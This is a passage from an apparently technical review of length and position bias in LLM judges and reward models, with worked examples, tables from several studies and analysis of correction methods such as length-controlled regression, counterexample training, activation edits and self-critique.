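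With the settings in their main analysis (λ of 1 and 1/τ² of 0.1), the four answers in the example give a coefficient of 1.5/1.1 = 1.36. Raising 1/τ² to 2 gives the correct value, 1.5/3 = 0.5, but an evaluator could not tell from the verdicts to choose that setting. With 30 answers in the same pattern and the original settings, the estimate gets slightly worse, rising to 1.48, because the pull toward zero weakens as N grows. Learning τ from the data does not help either, since each τ only selects a different point on the same flat line.

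The prior is centered on equal quality for short and long answers, and this assumption determines the result. An evaluator who expected long answers to be better by 1 could center the prior on that difference, and the same verdicts would then give a coefficient of 0.45 instead of 1.36.

In *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, Fan, Hou and Yu (2022) address the same ambiguity in a general ranking model. Each item's score is the sum of a part explained by its features and an intrinsic part. To obtain a unique solution, they require the intrinsic scores to be uncorrelated with the features. In the four-answer example, that requirement gives a length coefficient of exactly 1.5.

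Their constraint does no harm if the evaluator only wants the overall score. They give the example of basketball teams, where three-point shooting partly determines a team's rank and nobody would remove that effect before deciding which team is better. But an evaluator who corrects a judge for length discards the part of the score explained by length and ranks the answers by the rest, so any quality that the constraint assigned to length is lost.

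The length coefficients that Xu and colleagues report for their fifteen judges are more meaningful than this might suggest, because they assigned elaboration to the Moon overviews at random and rejected any assignment whose correlation with quality was 0.12 or more. This made the prior's assumption approximately true by design. The assumption may be false for ordinary answers, which is why the same correction helps on some benchmarks and hurts on others. Even for the Moon overviews, Xu and colleagues recommend using the coefficients only to compare judges.

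### Why AlpacaEval can estimate a coefficient

The proof requires each answer's quality score to be a free parameter. Length-controlled AlpacaEval instead gives each model one overall score, adjusted only for the difficulty of each instruction. Length is a dynamic feature here, like home advantage in sports, because the difference in length between a model's answer and the baseline's varies across instructions while the model's score stays the same.

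Dubois and colleagues count three parameters per model and one per instruction. With 120 models and 805 instructions, that makes 1,165 parameters to estimate from 96,600 verdicts, which is plenty of data. If every answer had its own quality score, there would be as many scores as verdicts, and the length coefficient would again have no unique value.

The regression's ability to do this depends on an assumption about quality. A model's answers are better on some instructions than others, and the difficulty term captures only part of this variation. The rest must be unrelated to length for the length coefficient to measure only bias. Otherwise, the regression attributes some of the effect of quality to length, as in the four-answer example, except that here the quality differences are between answers by the same model.

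Suppose an unbiased judge compares a model with the baseline. On half the instructions, the model knows the subject well, and its answers are two standard deviations longer than the baseline's and better by 0.6 in log-odds. On the other half, it matches the baseline in both length and quality. All the instructions are equally difficult for the baseline, so the difficulty term explains nothing. The model's true win rate is 57 percent, the average of 65 and 50. Ignoring the small penalty on the length coefficient, the regression fits these verdicts perfectly with a model score of zero and a length coefficient of 0.62. Setting the length term to zero then gives a corrected win rate of 50 percent, which removes all the credit for the model's better answers even though the judge has no length bias.

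Arena's style control relies on the same kind of assumption, since it also gives each model a single score across many prompts.

### The equal-length question

Dubois and colleagues describe their correction in causal terms. Replacing one model with another affects the verdict directly, through the quality of the response, and indirectly, through its length. They call length a mediator because it lies on a path from the model to the verdict. Their regression estimates a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing the model while holding length fixed at that of the baseline's answer.

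However, holding length fixed removes its legitimate effect on the verdict along with the spurious one, because a regression that uses only word count cannot distinguish a necessary step or a useful example from padding.

A user who reads answers as the models write them wants the real quality that comes with extra length to count. Suppose one model explains how to move a database in 600 words and includes the backup step, while another uses 200 words and leaves it out. The user would be better off with the first answer. What the second model might have written in 600 words matters only if the user intends to ask for that length.

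How well the first model would do at 200 words also depends on which words it cuts, and the regression doesn't specify that. An answer that dropped a redundant introduction would deserve a different verdict from one that dropped the backup step.

There is still a case for comparing models at equal length. Dubois and colleagues argue that people usually want a benchmark to evaluate the model rather than the combination of a model and a prompt, and a one-line prompt can change how much a model writes. A developer who plans to set the answer length may therefore care more about performance at equal length. Dubois and colleagues list among their method's limitations the simplifying assumption that people want to compare models at the same length.

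### Information that comes with length

Hu and colleagues split quality into desirability, which does not depend on length, and information mass, which rose with word count in GPT-4's answers. Holding length fixed therefore removes much of the difference in information between answers, including information that readers want.

To see how this affects win rates, they prompted a 2023 GPT-4 model in three ways and compared the results with its ordinary answers. The "quality enhancement" prompt asks for detailed, relevant and logical answers. The table shows the percentage of the time each set of answers beat the ordinary ones.

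| Prompt | Human graders | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The uncorrected win rates are within about 5 points of the human win rates, while the length-controlled ones are off by 7 to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled metric is inherently flawed because length affects what people prefer.

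That conclusion is only partly right. The same model wrote all the answers, so a metric that compares models at equal length should give a win rate close to 50 percent, as it does for the detailed and quality enhancement prompts. The human graders, however, chose which of two texts they preferred as written. An evaluator who wants to measure that preference should not use the length-controlled figure. The human win rates are also an imperfect standard, since the graders may have had their own length bias.

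Hu and colleagues also scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. Hu and colleagues present this as evidence of length bias, but their human graders preferred the answers in the same order, so a reward model with no length bias could have produced the same ranking.

Their own remedy, AdapAlpaca, compares each candidate answer with a baseline answer in the same length range. They had GPT-4 write five sets of baseline answers, of 0–200 words, 200–400 words and so on up to 1,000. With this method, the judge's win rates for the three prompts came within about one point of the human win rates.

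The agreement is close partly because the human graders also compared answers against the new baseline. Their win rate for the concise answers rose from 10.8 to 29.6 percent when the competing answers were short too. AdapAlpaca thus offers one way to compare answers at equal length, using real texts instead of a regression. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that writing to a fixed length can change an answer's meaning or quality. A 900-word baseline answer to a simple question will probably contain padding, which makes it easier to beat.

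One experiment used AdapAlpaca, which compares answers with baselines of matching length, to measure how much of the benefit of direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from length. DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, made the answers of three TÜLU 2 models about 40 percent longer. It raised the largest model's win rate by 8.3 points against the ordinary baseline and by 7.0 points against baselines of matching length. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. The win rates started from different levels, so log-odds give a fairer comparison. On that scale, between half and two-thirds of the gain remains when the lengths match. A correction that treated the whole gain as length bias would have removed a real improvement.

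### The same content at two lengths

An evaluator can escape the non-identifiability proof by presenting the same content at two lengths. (Trusted labels are another way out.) Xu and colleagues wrote a terse and an elaborated version of each Moon overview from the same six statements, and gave both versions one quality score in the model. When the judge compares them, with the elaborated version first, quality cancels:

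$$\theta+c\,x_{\text{elaborated}}-\theta-c\,x_{\text{terse}}+\kappa=c\,(x_{\text{elaborated}}-x_{\text{terse}})+\kappa$$

Suppose c is 0.5 and κ is 0.4, and the two versions differ by one unit of x. The elaborated version then has log-odds of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second. The average is 0.5, which is c.

In the four-answer example, a long version of the worst short answer would receive a score of 0.5, which rules out the other two explanations in the table. The short version would have a quality of 0, but the long version would have a quality of 0.5 if c were 0 and −1 if c were 1.5. Only a c of 0.5 gives both versions the same quality. In the proof, δ must then be zero, because adding δ times length would otherwise give different qualities to two versions of the same content, which must have the same quality under the model.

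Xu and colleagues analyzed the 48 pools twice, first with a separate quality score for each text and then with one score for each pair of versions. The verdicts were the same both times. The table shows how much the profile likelihood varied for values of c within 1 of the estimate.

| Different contents in the pool | Ordered comparisons | Separate quality scores | Shared quality scores |
|---|---|---|---|
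| 8 | 240 | 0.0 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 870 | 0.0 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 2,450 | 0.0 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 6,320 | 0.0 nats | 172.7 nats |

With 40 contents, the best value of c makes the verdicts about 10⁷⁵ times as probable as the worst value in that range. This ratio probably overstates the certainty, because the likelihood treats the verdicts as independent. A judge that misjudges a statement once may misjudge it in every comparison that includes it.

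Most of the evidence about the bias is indirect, because with 40 contents, only 80 of the 6,320 comparisons are between two versions of the same content. Comparisons between different contents also reveal the bias. Suppose the judge compares an elaborated version of A with a terse version of B, and then a terse version of A with an elaborated version of B. If A's lead in quality is g and the bias toward elaboration is c, the log-odds for A, apart from position, are g + c in the first comparison and g − c in the second. The difference is 2c, which doesn't depend on g.

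### The remaining influence of the prior

With shared quality scores, an evaluator can estimate c without a prior. In the pools with 40 contents, adding a prior still changed the estimate by an average of 0.09 when λ was 0.2, 0.30 when λ was 1, and 0.66 when λ was 5.

Through ordinary shrinkage, a high λ pulls the quality scores together, and Xu and colleagues found that it also pulled c steadily toward zero. The estimate of c moved most for Llama, whose verdicts depended mainly on quality. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, whose verdicts depended almost entirely on elaboration, it only moved from −1.234 to −1.211 as λ rose from 0.2 to 5.

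Shrinkage can be remedied, unlike the choice of a point on a flat line. It diminishes with more data, and the evaluator can reduce it immediately by choosing a weaker prior. The strength of the prior still matters in practice. Xu and colleagues used a λ of 1 in their main analysis, and a shift of 0.30 is large compared with the length coefficients of about 1 to 1.8 that they report for their most biased judges.

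### When a rewrite changes the content

The method depends on the two versions being equally good. If elaboration changes an answer's quality by q, the comparison measures c + q instead of c. A helpful clarification makes the judge look more biased than it is, and a distracting clause makes it look less biased. The original regression also mixes bias with quality, but the problem is easier to detect here because people can read the two versions side by side and decide whether one is better.

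Xu and colleagues kept q small by adding clauses without content to a fixed list of statements. The resulting c describes how the judge responds to that kind of elaboration. It may not apply to repeated sentences, extra examples or a longer derivation.

For ordinary answers, an evaluator would probably have a language model write the second version. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that such rewrites also make unintended changes. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for length and deducts 0.3 for typos, and GPT-4o shortens a long answer that contains typos. Only the original loses 0.3 for typos, so the measured effect of length is 0.2 instead of 0.5.

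To solve this, Reber and colleagues rewrite the answer twice. GPT-4o shortens the original and then lengthens the short version, and the evaluator compares the two rewrites. Neither contains typos, so the difference is 0.5. They prove that the method gives the right result on average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature being measured.

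The first assumption is plausible for typos but doubtful for length. Shortening an answer may delete a useful example, and a model that then lengthens the short version has no information about what the example was. It may add a different example or filler. The two rewrites would then differ systematically in content, and the second rewrite would not cancel the difference.

Reber and colleagues also distinguish the effect of adding a feature to answers that lack it from the effect of removing it from answers that have it, and they see no reason to expect the two to be equal. A judge might give a higher score for an extra paragraph in a 50-word answer but not in a 900-word one. An evaluator who measures the length bonus by lengthening short answers could therefore deduct too much from long ones.

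## Changing the judge through training, internal edits and prompts

Instead of deducting for length from a judge's scores, a developer can change the judge itself by training it on new examples, editing its internal state as it runs, or rewording its prompt. The developer still has to distinguish spurious length from useful length. In training, the developer does this through the choice of examples, and a badly chosen set can teach the judge that long answers are bad.

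### Counterexamples

In 2024, judges were trained mostly on preference data whose chosen answers tended to be long, often because GPT-4 had written them. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) added pairs in which the worse answer has the features judges are biased toward. A judge that relies on style gets these pairs wrong, so training on them pushes it to rely on something else.

Park and colleagues produced the worse answers in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 turned an instruction into a similar but different one and answered that, producing a polished answer to the wrong question. The good answer came from an existing dataset or from the weaker GPT-3.5. In the second, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact or a missing part. They then dropped the pairs that two existing judges both got right. This filter and other checks removed about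 60 percent of the candidates and left 8,504 pairs.

Two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were trained as judges, one on 268,000 human preference examples and the other on the same examples plus the new pairs. On LLMBar's Neighbor subset, where the worse answer is superficially appealing, the new pairs raised accuracy from 64 to 81 percent. Accuracy also rose on ordinary pairs, from 81.5 to 86.5 percent on LLMBar's Natural subset and from 74 to 78 percent on human verdicts from MT-Bench.

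The judge also became more consistent when the answers were swapped, although the new pairs don't teach it anything about order. On LLMBar, the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders rose from 83 to 92 percent. This is probably because the judge sees a larger difference in quality between answers, so fewer pairs are close enough for a position bonus to change the verdict. Both versions of the judge had trained on every pair in both orders. Without the swapped copies, accuracy on LLMBar fell from 81 to 76 percent, but consistency fell only from 92 to 88.5 percent, and consistency on MT-Bench hardly changed.

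Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction, so they recommend it only as a supplement to other data. GPT-4 also wrote most of the bad answers, so a judge could do well on the new pairs by learning to reject GPT-4's style. When they applied the data to a reward model, its accuracy rose from 65 to 81 percent on difficult chat pairs but fell from 99.4 to 97.2 percent on ordinary ones.

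The proportion of counterexamples determines how strong the correction is, as the size of a deduction does. The right proportion depends on how biased the rest of the data is, which the developer usually doesn't know.

### Training against twelve biases

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) sort twelve biases, including length and position, into four groups and target each bias separately in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. For length and other features of an answer's style, they keep the good answer unchanged and have GPT-4o write extra wrong answers with that feature. For position, they change the order of the answers. GPT-4o then checks that the good answer is still the better one, and this check removed 11.9 percent of the generated examples.

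A reward model trained on this data compares the good answer with all the bad ones at once. If s⁺ is the score of the good answer and s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of the bad ones, training minimizes

$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

where τ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in score. With a single bad answer and a τ of 1, the fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability that the good answer wins. Judges that write out their verdicts get different training. They first imitate a small set of GPT-4o's written judgments and then go through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a deduction of 0.5 for output in the wrong format.

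To test the result, Zhou and colleagues took answer pairs that people had judged and altered them to mislead the judge. For the length items, they made the worse answer wordier and the better one less wordy. They kept only the altered pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human verdict. The last column of the table shows the percentage of a judge's correct verdicts on the original pairs that became wrong on the altered ones.

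| Judge and training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | Right verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B prompted judge, untrained | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Same, trained without the new data | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Same, OffsetBias data | 74.8 | 66.9 | 20.5 |
| Same, data for twelve biases | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, ordinary training | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 |
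| Same, OffsetBias data | 78.4 | 63.5 | 27.7 |
| Same, data for the listed biases | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the data. For a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, the new data alone cut the share of lost verdicts from 33.3 to 14.4 percent with an ordinary pairwise loss. Switching to the loss above reduced it to 12.2 percent.

The Llama reward model ended up more accurate on the altered pairs (83.7 percent) than on the originals (77.2 percent). A judge that ignores the added features should do about equally well on both, so the model may now be penalizing answers that have them. Alternatively, the altered pairs may be easier than the originals, because Gemini's review kept only those that a strong judge gets right. The averages also cover nine biases for reward models, so they don't show what happened with length in particular.

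The share of lost verdicts cannot show whether a judge's bias has reversed. On the length items, a judge that always rejected the longer answer would lose no correct verdicts and get a perfect score. Detecting the reversal requires pairs in which the longer answer is better.

Results on other test sets are partly reassuring. The Llama reward model was more accurate than with ordinary training on RewardBench (89.9 versus 89.4 percent) and RM-Bench (70.1 versus 67.3 percent), but less accurate on JudgeBench (56.6 versus 60.6 percent).

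### Separating queries by the length they need

Counterexamples teach one attitude to length for all requests. Bu and colleagues let the attitude depend on the query. Their reward model has three small output layers on top of a shared language model. For a query x and an answer y, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Here q is meant to capture quality apart from length, ℓ captures the preference for length, and w is how much length should count for this query. A request for a simple explanation of a difficult subject might get a large w, while a question with a one-line answer might get a small one.

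Nothing in the formula by itself makes q represent quality or ℓ represent length. The training therefore adds further terms to the usual loss on human verdicts. One term is

$$|\rho(q,L)|-\rho(\ell,L)$$

where L is the number of tokens in the answer and ρ is the correlation across a batch of training examples. Minimizing it pushes the correlation between q and length toward zero and the correlation between ℓ and length toward one. Another term keeps the two layers' weights at right angles, so that they draw on different information. Forcing q to be uncorrelated with length strips out some real quality too, but the model can restore it through w on queries where human verdicts favor long answers.

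Bu and colleagues compared this adaptive model with two earlier corrections, one that changes the training data (Bal) and one that changes the model (Odin). They used Vicuna-7B, an old base model, and verdicts on answers to web questions. They divided the answer pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs |
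|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Bal | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bal and Odin more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs and lowered overall accuracy. The adaptive model lost less accuracy on those pairs but also gained less on length-neutral pairs. Its overall accuracy was one point higher than the uncorrected model's.

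The two groups are defined by which answer people chose, not by what the query required. If people picked long answers to some kinds of question merely because they looked thorough, w would learn to reward length on those questions. The adaptive model can therefore match human preferences more closely without getting any better at measuring the quality a careful reader would see.

The differences grew when Bu and colleagues used the reward models for reinforcement learning. The language model's answers averaged 198 tokens before this training. Afterward, they averaged 261 with the uncorrected reward, 228 with the adaptive one, 206 with Odin, and 125 with Bal. GPT-4o then compared each of the other models' answers with those of the model trained on the uncorrected reward. On length-sensitive queries, the Bal model won 20 percent of comparisons and lost 56 percent, while the adaptive model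 won 40 percent and lost 30 percent. On length-neutral queries, the adaptive model won 34 percent and lost 26 percent. GPT-4o may itself favor longer answers, but that wouldn't explain why the adaptive model won more often than it lost, since its answers were shorter on average.

### Reward models that now penalize length

Bal and Odin were research methods, but Fein and colleagues found the same reversal in reward models that developers use. They built triplets of solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved each problem 100 times, and they took one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. For the third solution, the same model rewrote the correct one much more verbosely, at an average of 477 words.

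The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. DeBERTa is a 2023 model whose training data was not curated to reduce length bias. The other models, from the Skywork and AllenAI series, were trained on data curated against verbosity and were near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose | Change |
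|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7 percent reflects a preference for length, not mathematical skill. The four newer models could distinguish them, but each made more mistakes when the correct solution was verbose. Expanding a correct solution eliminated about four-fifths of AllenAI-Llama-8B's advantage over chance.

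Part of the drop could be justified, because an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the expansions and some may contain mistakes or confusing steps that were not in the concise solutions. But an error in the explanation would have to be serious to make a correct solution worse than one with the wrong final answer.

The direction of the bias also depends on the task. When Zhou and colleagues tested the same AllenAI model on general requests, lengthening the worse answer and trimming the better one overturned 38 percent of its correct verdicts, compared with 15.5 percent for Skywork-Llama-8B. A reward model can penalize verbose answers in mathematics and still favor them on other tasks. Adding a fixed bonus per word to correct the first bias would worsen the second.

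### Removing a direction from the internal state

Fein and colleagues propose a correction that requires no retraining. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, h. They average h over verbose correct solutions, subtract the average over concise correct solutions, and scale the difference to length one. The result, p, is a direction in which h tends to move when a correct solution gets longer. The edit is

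$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

The product p·h measures how far the state h extends along the direction p, and α sets how much of that component to remove. At α = 1, the edited state has no component along p.

The effect on the reward is easy to work out if the last layer multiplies h by a list of weights u and adds the results. The reward is then u·h plus a constant, and the edited reward is

$$r'=r-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)(u\cdot p)$$

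The model rewards this direction if u·p is positive and penalizes it if u·p is negative. Suppose p·h is 4 for a verbose solution and 1 for a concise one, and u·p is −0.5. The direction then contributes −2 to the verbose solution's reward and −0.5 to the concise one's, which puts the verbose solution at a disadvantage of 1.5. The edit multiplies this effect by 1 − α, so an α of 0.5 halves the disadvantage, an α of 1 removes it, and an α of 1.5 turns it into an advantage of 0.75.

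The same formula therefore lowers the rewards of verbose solutions in DeBERTa and raises them in the newer models. An evaluator doesn't have to know which way a model is biased, as they would with a penalty per word. The edit still removes anything useful that lies along p. Because both sets of solutions are correct and answer the same questions, p should contain little about correctness, but it may contain something about clarity or detail.

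With an α of 1, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2 to 75.5 percent, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71.0 to 81.4 percent. Skywork-Llama-8B improved by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by at most one point for all four newer models. DeBERTa's gap closed almost completely, but its accuracy was then about 46 percent on both kinds of solution, showing that it could not grade the problems even without its length bias.

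One direction doesn't always hold all the information about length. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell verbose from concise solutions using h, then removed the direction it found and trained another. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the score fell from 0.996 for the first classifier to 0.509 for the second, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so the smaller model still held a good deal of information about length in other directions.

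They used the same technique for position bias. A reward model scores one answer at a time, but the question may list several options, and the model may favor the option listed first or last. Editing out the position directions reduced this bias substantially in DeBERTa but often only slightly in the newer models. On GSM8K questions with the options written in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, and the edit reduced this gap to 19 points.

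### Picking the best of 64 answers

The triplets use solutions of very different lengths, while a system that samples several answers usually chooses among answers closer in length. Fein and colleagues therefore generated 64 answers to each prompt with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and had each reward model pick one. The prompts were 512 open-ended ones from AlpacaEval and 807 GSM8K questions, none of which they had used to find the directions.

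The table shows the within-prompt correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval, and the length-controlled win rate of the edited model's picks against the unedited model's. A win rate of 50 percent means no change. The last column gives the share of GSM8K picks that were correct.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation, before and after | Win rate after edit | GSM8K accuracy, before and after |
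|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168, 0.005 | 54.4% | 32.8%, 36.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088, 0.041 | 51.8% | 65.8%, 65.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065, 0.032 | 51.7% | 71.9%, 71.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061, −0.011 | 46.2% | 71.5%, 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134, 0.087 | 51.5% | 68.3%, 68.5% |

Average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. The other four reward models averaged 69.4 percent before and after. The edit had little to correct in them because their rewards barely correlated with length among these 64 solutions. One small model's ordinary solutions probably vary much less in length than the triplets do.

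On AlpacaEval, the edit moved all five correlations toward zero, but AllenAI-Llama-8B's picks became significantly worse. The direction isolated length less cleanly here because Fein and colleagues computed it from the two longest and two shortest answers to each of 293 other prompts, and these answers can differ in content as well as wording. The edit may therefore have removed some of AllenAI-Llama-8B's legitimate judgment about quality. The Skywork models' win rates are only slightly above 50 percent, and they measure preference at equal length, not what a reader would choose.

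Huang and colleagues' local regression, which estimates the effect of length across all prompts together, did worse in the same tests. It lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5 to 67.9 percent. It also raised the correlation between reward and length among solutions to the same question from 0.03 to 0.15, introducing a length preference where there had been hardly any.

### Strength of the edit

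Fein and colleagues varied α only in an experiment on confidence, not length. They added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should favor high confidence when it has identified the right answer and low confidence when it hasn't. The table gives the correlation between the preferred confidence level and whether the model was right.

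| Reward model | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full removal (α = 1) doubled the correlation, but α = 1.5 destroyed it. For the two Llama models, full removal was already too much. Their preference for confident answers apparently contained information about correctness, which the edit removed along with the bias. The best edit strength for length bias may follow a different pattern, but an evaluator who sets α to 1 without trying smaller values assumes that nothing along p is worth keeping.

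### Warnings, detectors and self-critique

Developers who use a closed model can't retrain it or access its internal state, but they can change what it reads. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing so. The first is a warning in the prompt that describes the bias before the judge decides. The second is an external detector, a separate model that checks the verdict for bias before the judge reconsiders. The third is self-critique, in which the judge checks its own verdict and then reconsiders. Both kinds of critique need two extra calls per verdict.

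Yang, Bao and colleagues presented the detector in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (NeurIPS 2025). They took GSM8K answer pairs in which the correct answer included its working, and cut that answer to the final number. The correct answer was then about 2 tokens long, compared with about 139 for the wrong one. They labeled a verdict biased if the judge was right on the original pair but wrong on the shortened one. A larger reasoning model explained each case, and they trained smaller models on about 1,670 explanations that had reached the right label. These explanations covered length, position and two other biases.

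Yang and colleagues also trained a detector on the labels alone. It did well on the ordinary test, but its accuracy dropped to zero on a new set in which the longer answer was always right, apparently because it had learned to call any choice of the longer answer biased. The detector trained on explanations remained accurate on that set.

With the 8-billion-parameter version of the detector, GPT-4o's accuracy on the cut pairs rose from 72 to 91 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 20 to 92 percent. But Llama was right on both the cut pair and its original in only 44 percent of cases. Even if it was right on the original in all of the 8 percent where it got the cut pair wrong, its accuracy on the originals was at most 52 percent. Llama was therefore near chance when the answers were similar in length, but almost always right when the correct answer was very short. The detector's explanations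 may have supplied the mathematics or steered the judge toward short answers.

Yin and colleagues used the same kind of cut pairs with newer judges. To measure position bias, they report how often the verdict stayed the same when two chatbot answers swapped places, using 500 examples for each figure.

| Judge | Measure | No warning | Warning | External detector | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
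| Claude Opus 4.6 | Accuracy, short answer right | 94.0% | 95.2% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Accuracy, short answer right | 95.0% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Accuracy, short answer right | 76.4% | 75.4% | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same verdict in both orders | 87.4% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Same verdict in both orders | 80.0% | 83.9% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
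| Gemma 4 26B | Same verdict in both orders | 83.7% | 86.4% | 60.4% | 87.8% |

Warnings about length made almost no difference. Self-critique helped all three judges, and it helped Gemma the most. Extra thinking time doesn't seem to explain the gain, at least for Claude, whose accuracy was 98.6 percent when it checked for verbosity but only 94.8 percent when it checked for bias in general. Small differences in the table may be noise, because Claude's consistency with self-critique varied between 91 and 93 percent across the paper's experiments.

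None of the length items shows whether these methods turn judges against good long answers, because the short answer is correct in every one. A judge that always picked the shorter answer would score 100 percent. A bias against long answers is a reasonable worry because the warning prohibits penalizing short answers and favoring long ones, but not penalizing long ones. Yin and colleagues did not include pairs with a correct long answer and an incorrect short one, which Fein and colleagues' triplets could provide.

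For one other bias, their figures do show what happened to correct verdicts. When wrong answers cited invented studies, Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 mistakes in 500 cases. Self-critique corrected 28 of them and, according to Yin and colleagues, overturned no correct verdicts. The warning corrected 62, but correct verdicts rose by only 59, so it must have overturned three. That is a small loss, but a judge has more legitimate reasons to favor a long answer than one with a fake reference, so the result may not apply to length bias.

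The position results don't rule out overcorrection either. The warning is written for a judge that favors the first answer and prompts it to reconsider the second, which could worsen the bias of the many judges that already favor the second. With the external detector, all three judges became less consistent. This would happen if a judge preferred the same answer in both orders, but the detector flagged that choice as biased whenever the answer came first, and the judge then switched. Random switching would have the same effect, and the consistency figures don't show whether the judges ended up favoring the first answer or the second.

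## Corrections that move the bias elsewhere

Evaluators usually check a length correction by measuring the correlation between length and score again. Even if that correlation is near zero, the corrected scores may still strongly favor short or long answers to the same request. Removing a length bias can also push a model toward another spurious feature, such as a confident tone. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three authors with the paper that introduced the activation edit, examines both problems.

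### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a simple request and two to a complex one. The two answers to each request are equally good and get the same score, so the model has no length bias. It scores the answers to the complex request higher, and those answers also happen to be longer.

| Request | Length | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
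| Simple | 100 words | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Simple | 300 words | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Complex | 500 words | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Complex | 700 words | 3.0 | 0.2 |

Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is 0.89. A straight line fitted to the original scores rises by 0.4 per 100 words. Subtracting 0.4 per 100 words from each score brings the pooled correlation with length to zero. But the shorter answer now scores 0.8 higher on each prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is −1.

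Both can be true because the pooled covariance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{pooled}}=\text{average covariance within prompts}+\text{covariance of the prompt averages}$$

With length in hundreds of words, the association between length and the original scores is 2, with 0 coming from within prompts and 2 from differences between prompts. After correction, the total is 0, with −0.4 from within prompts and 0.4 from between them. The regression reached zero by creating a preference for short answers within each prompt, which offsets the remaining difference between prompts.

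Best-of-N sampling depends only on the first part, because it compares answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 points to every answer to the complex request would change the pooled correlation but not the chosen answer. If the evaluator applies the same deduction to a new request, where a 300-word answer is better than a 100-word one by 0.5, the longer answer loses 0.8 relative to the shorter one and ends up 0.3 behind.

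*Reward Bias Substitution* reports this pattern for Huang and colleagues' calibration, which subtracts the average reward at each length. Across five reward models, the calibration reduced the average size of the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four recent models ended with negative correlations, three of which were larger in size than before.

On GSM8K, the within-prompt correlations between reward and length were positive for all five models after calibration, and larger than before for the four recent models. The calibration probably had the opposite effect there because harder problems lead to longer solutions and lower rewards. When the problems are pooled, rewards therefore fall with length, and removing that trend adds a bonus for length within each problem.

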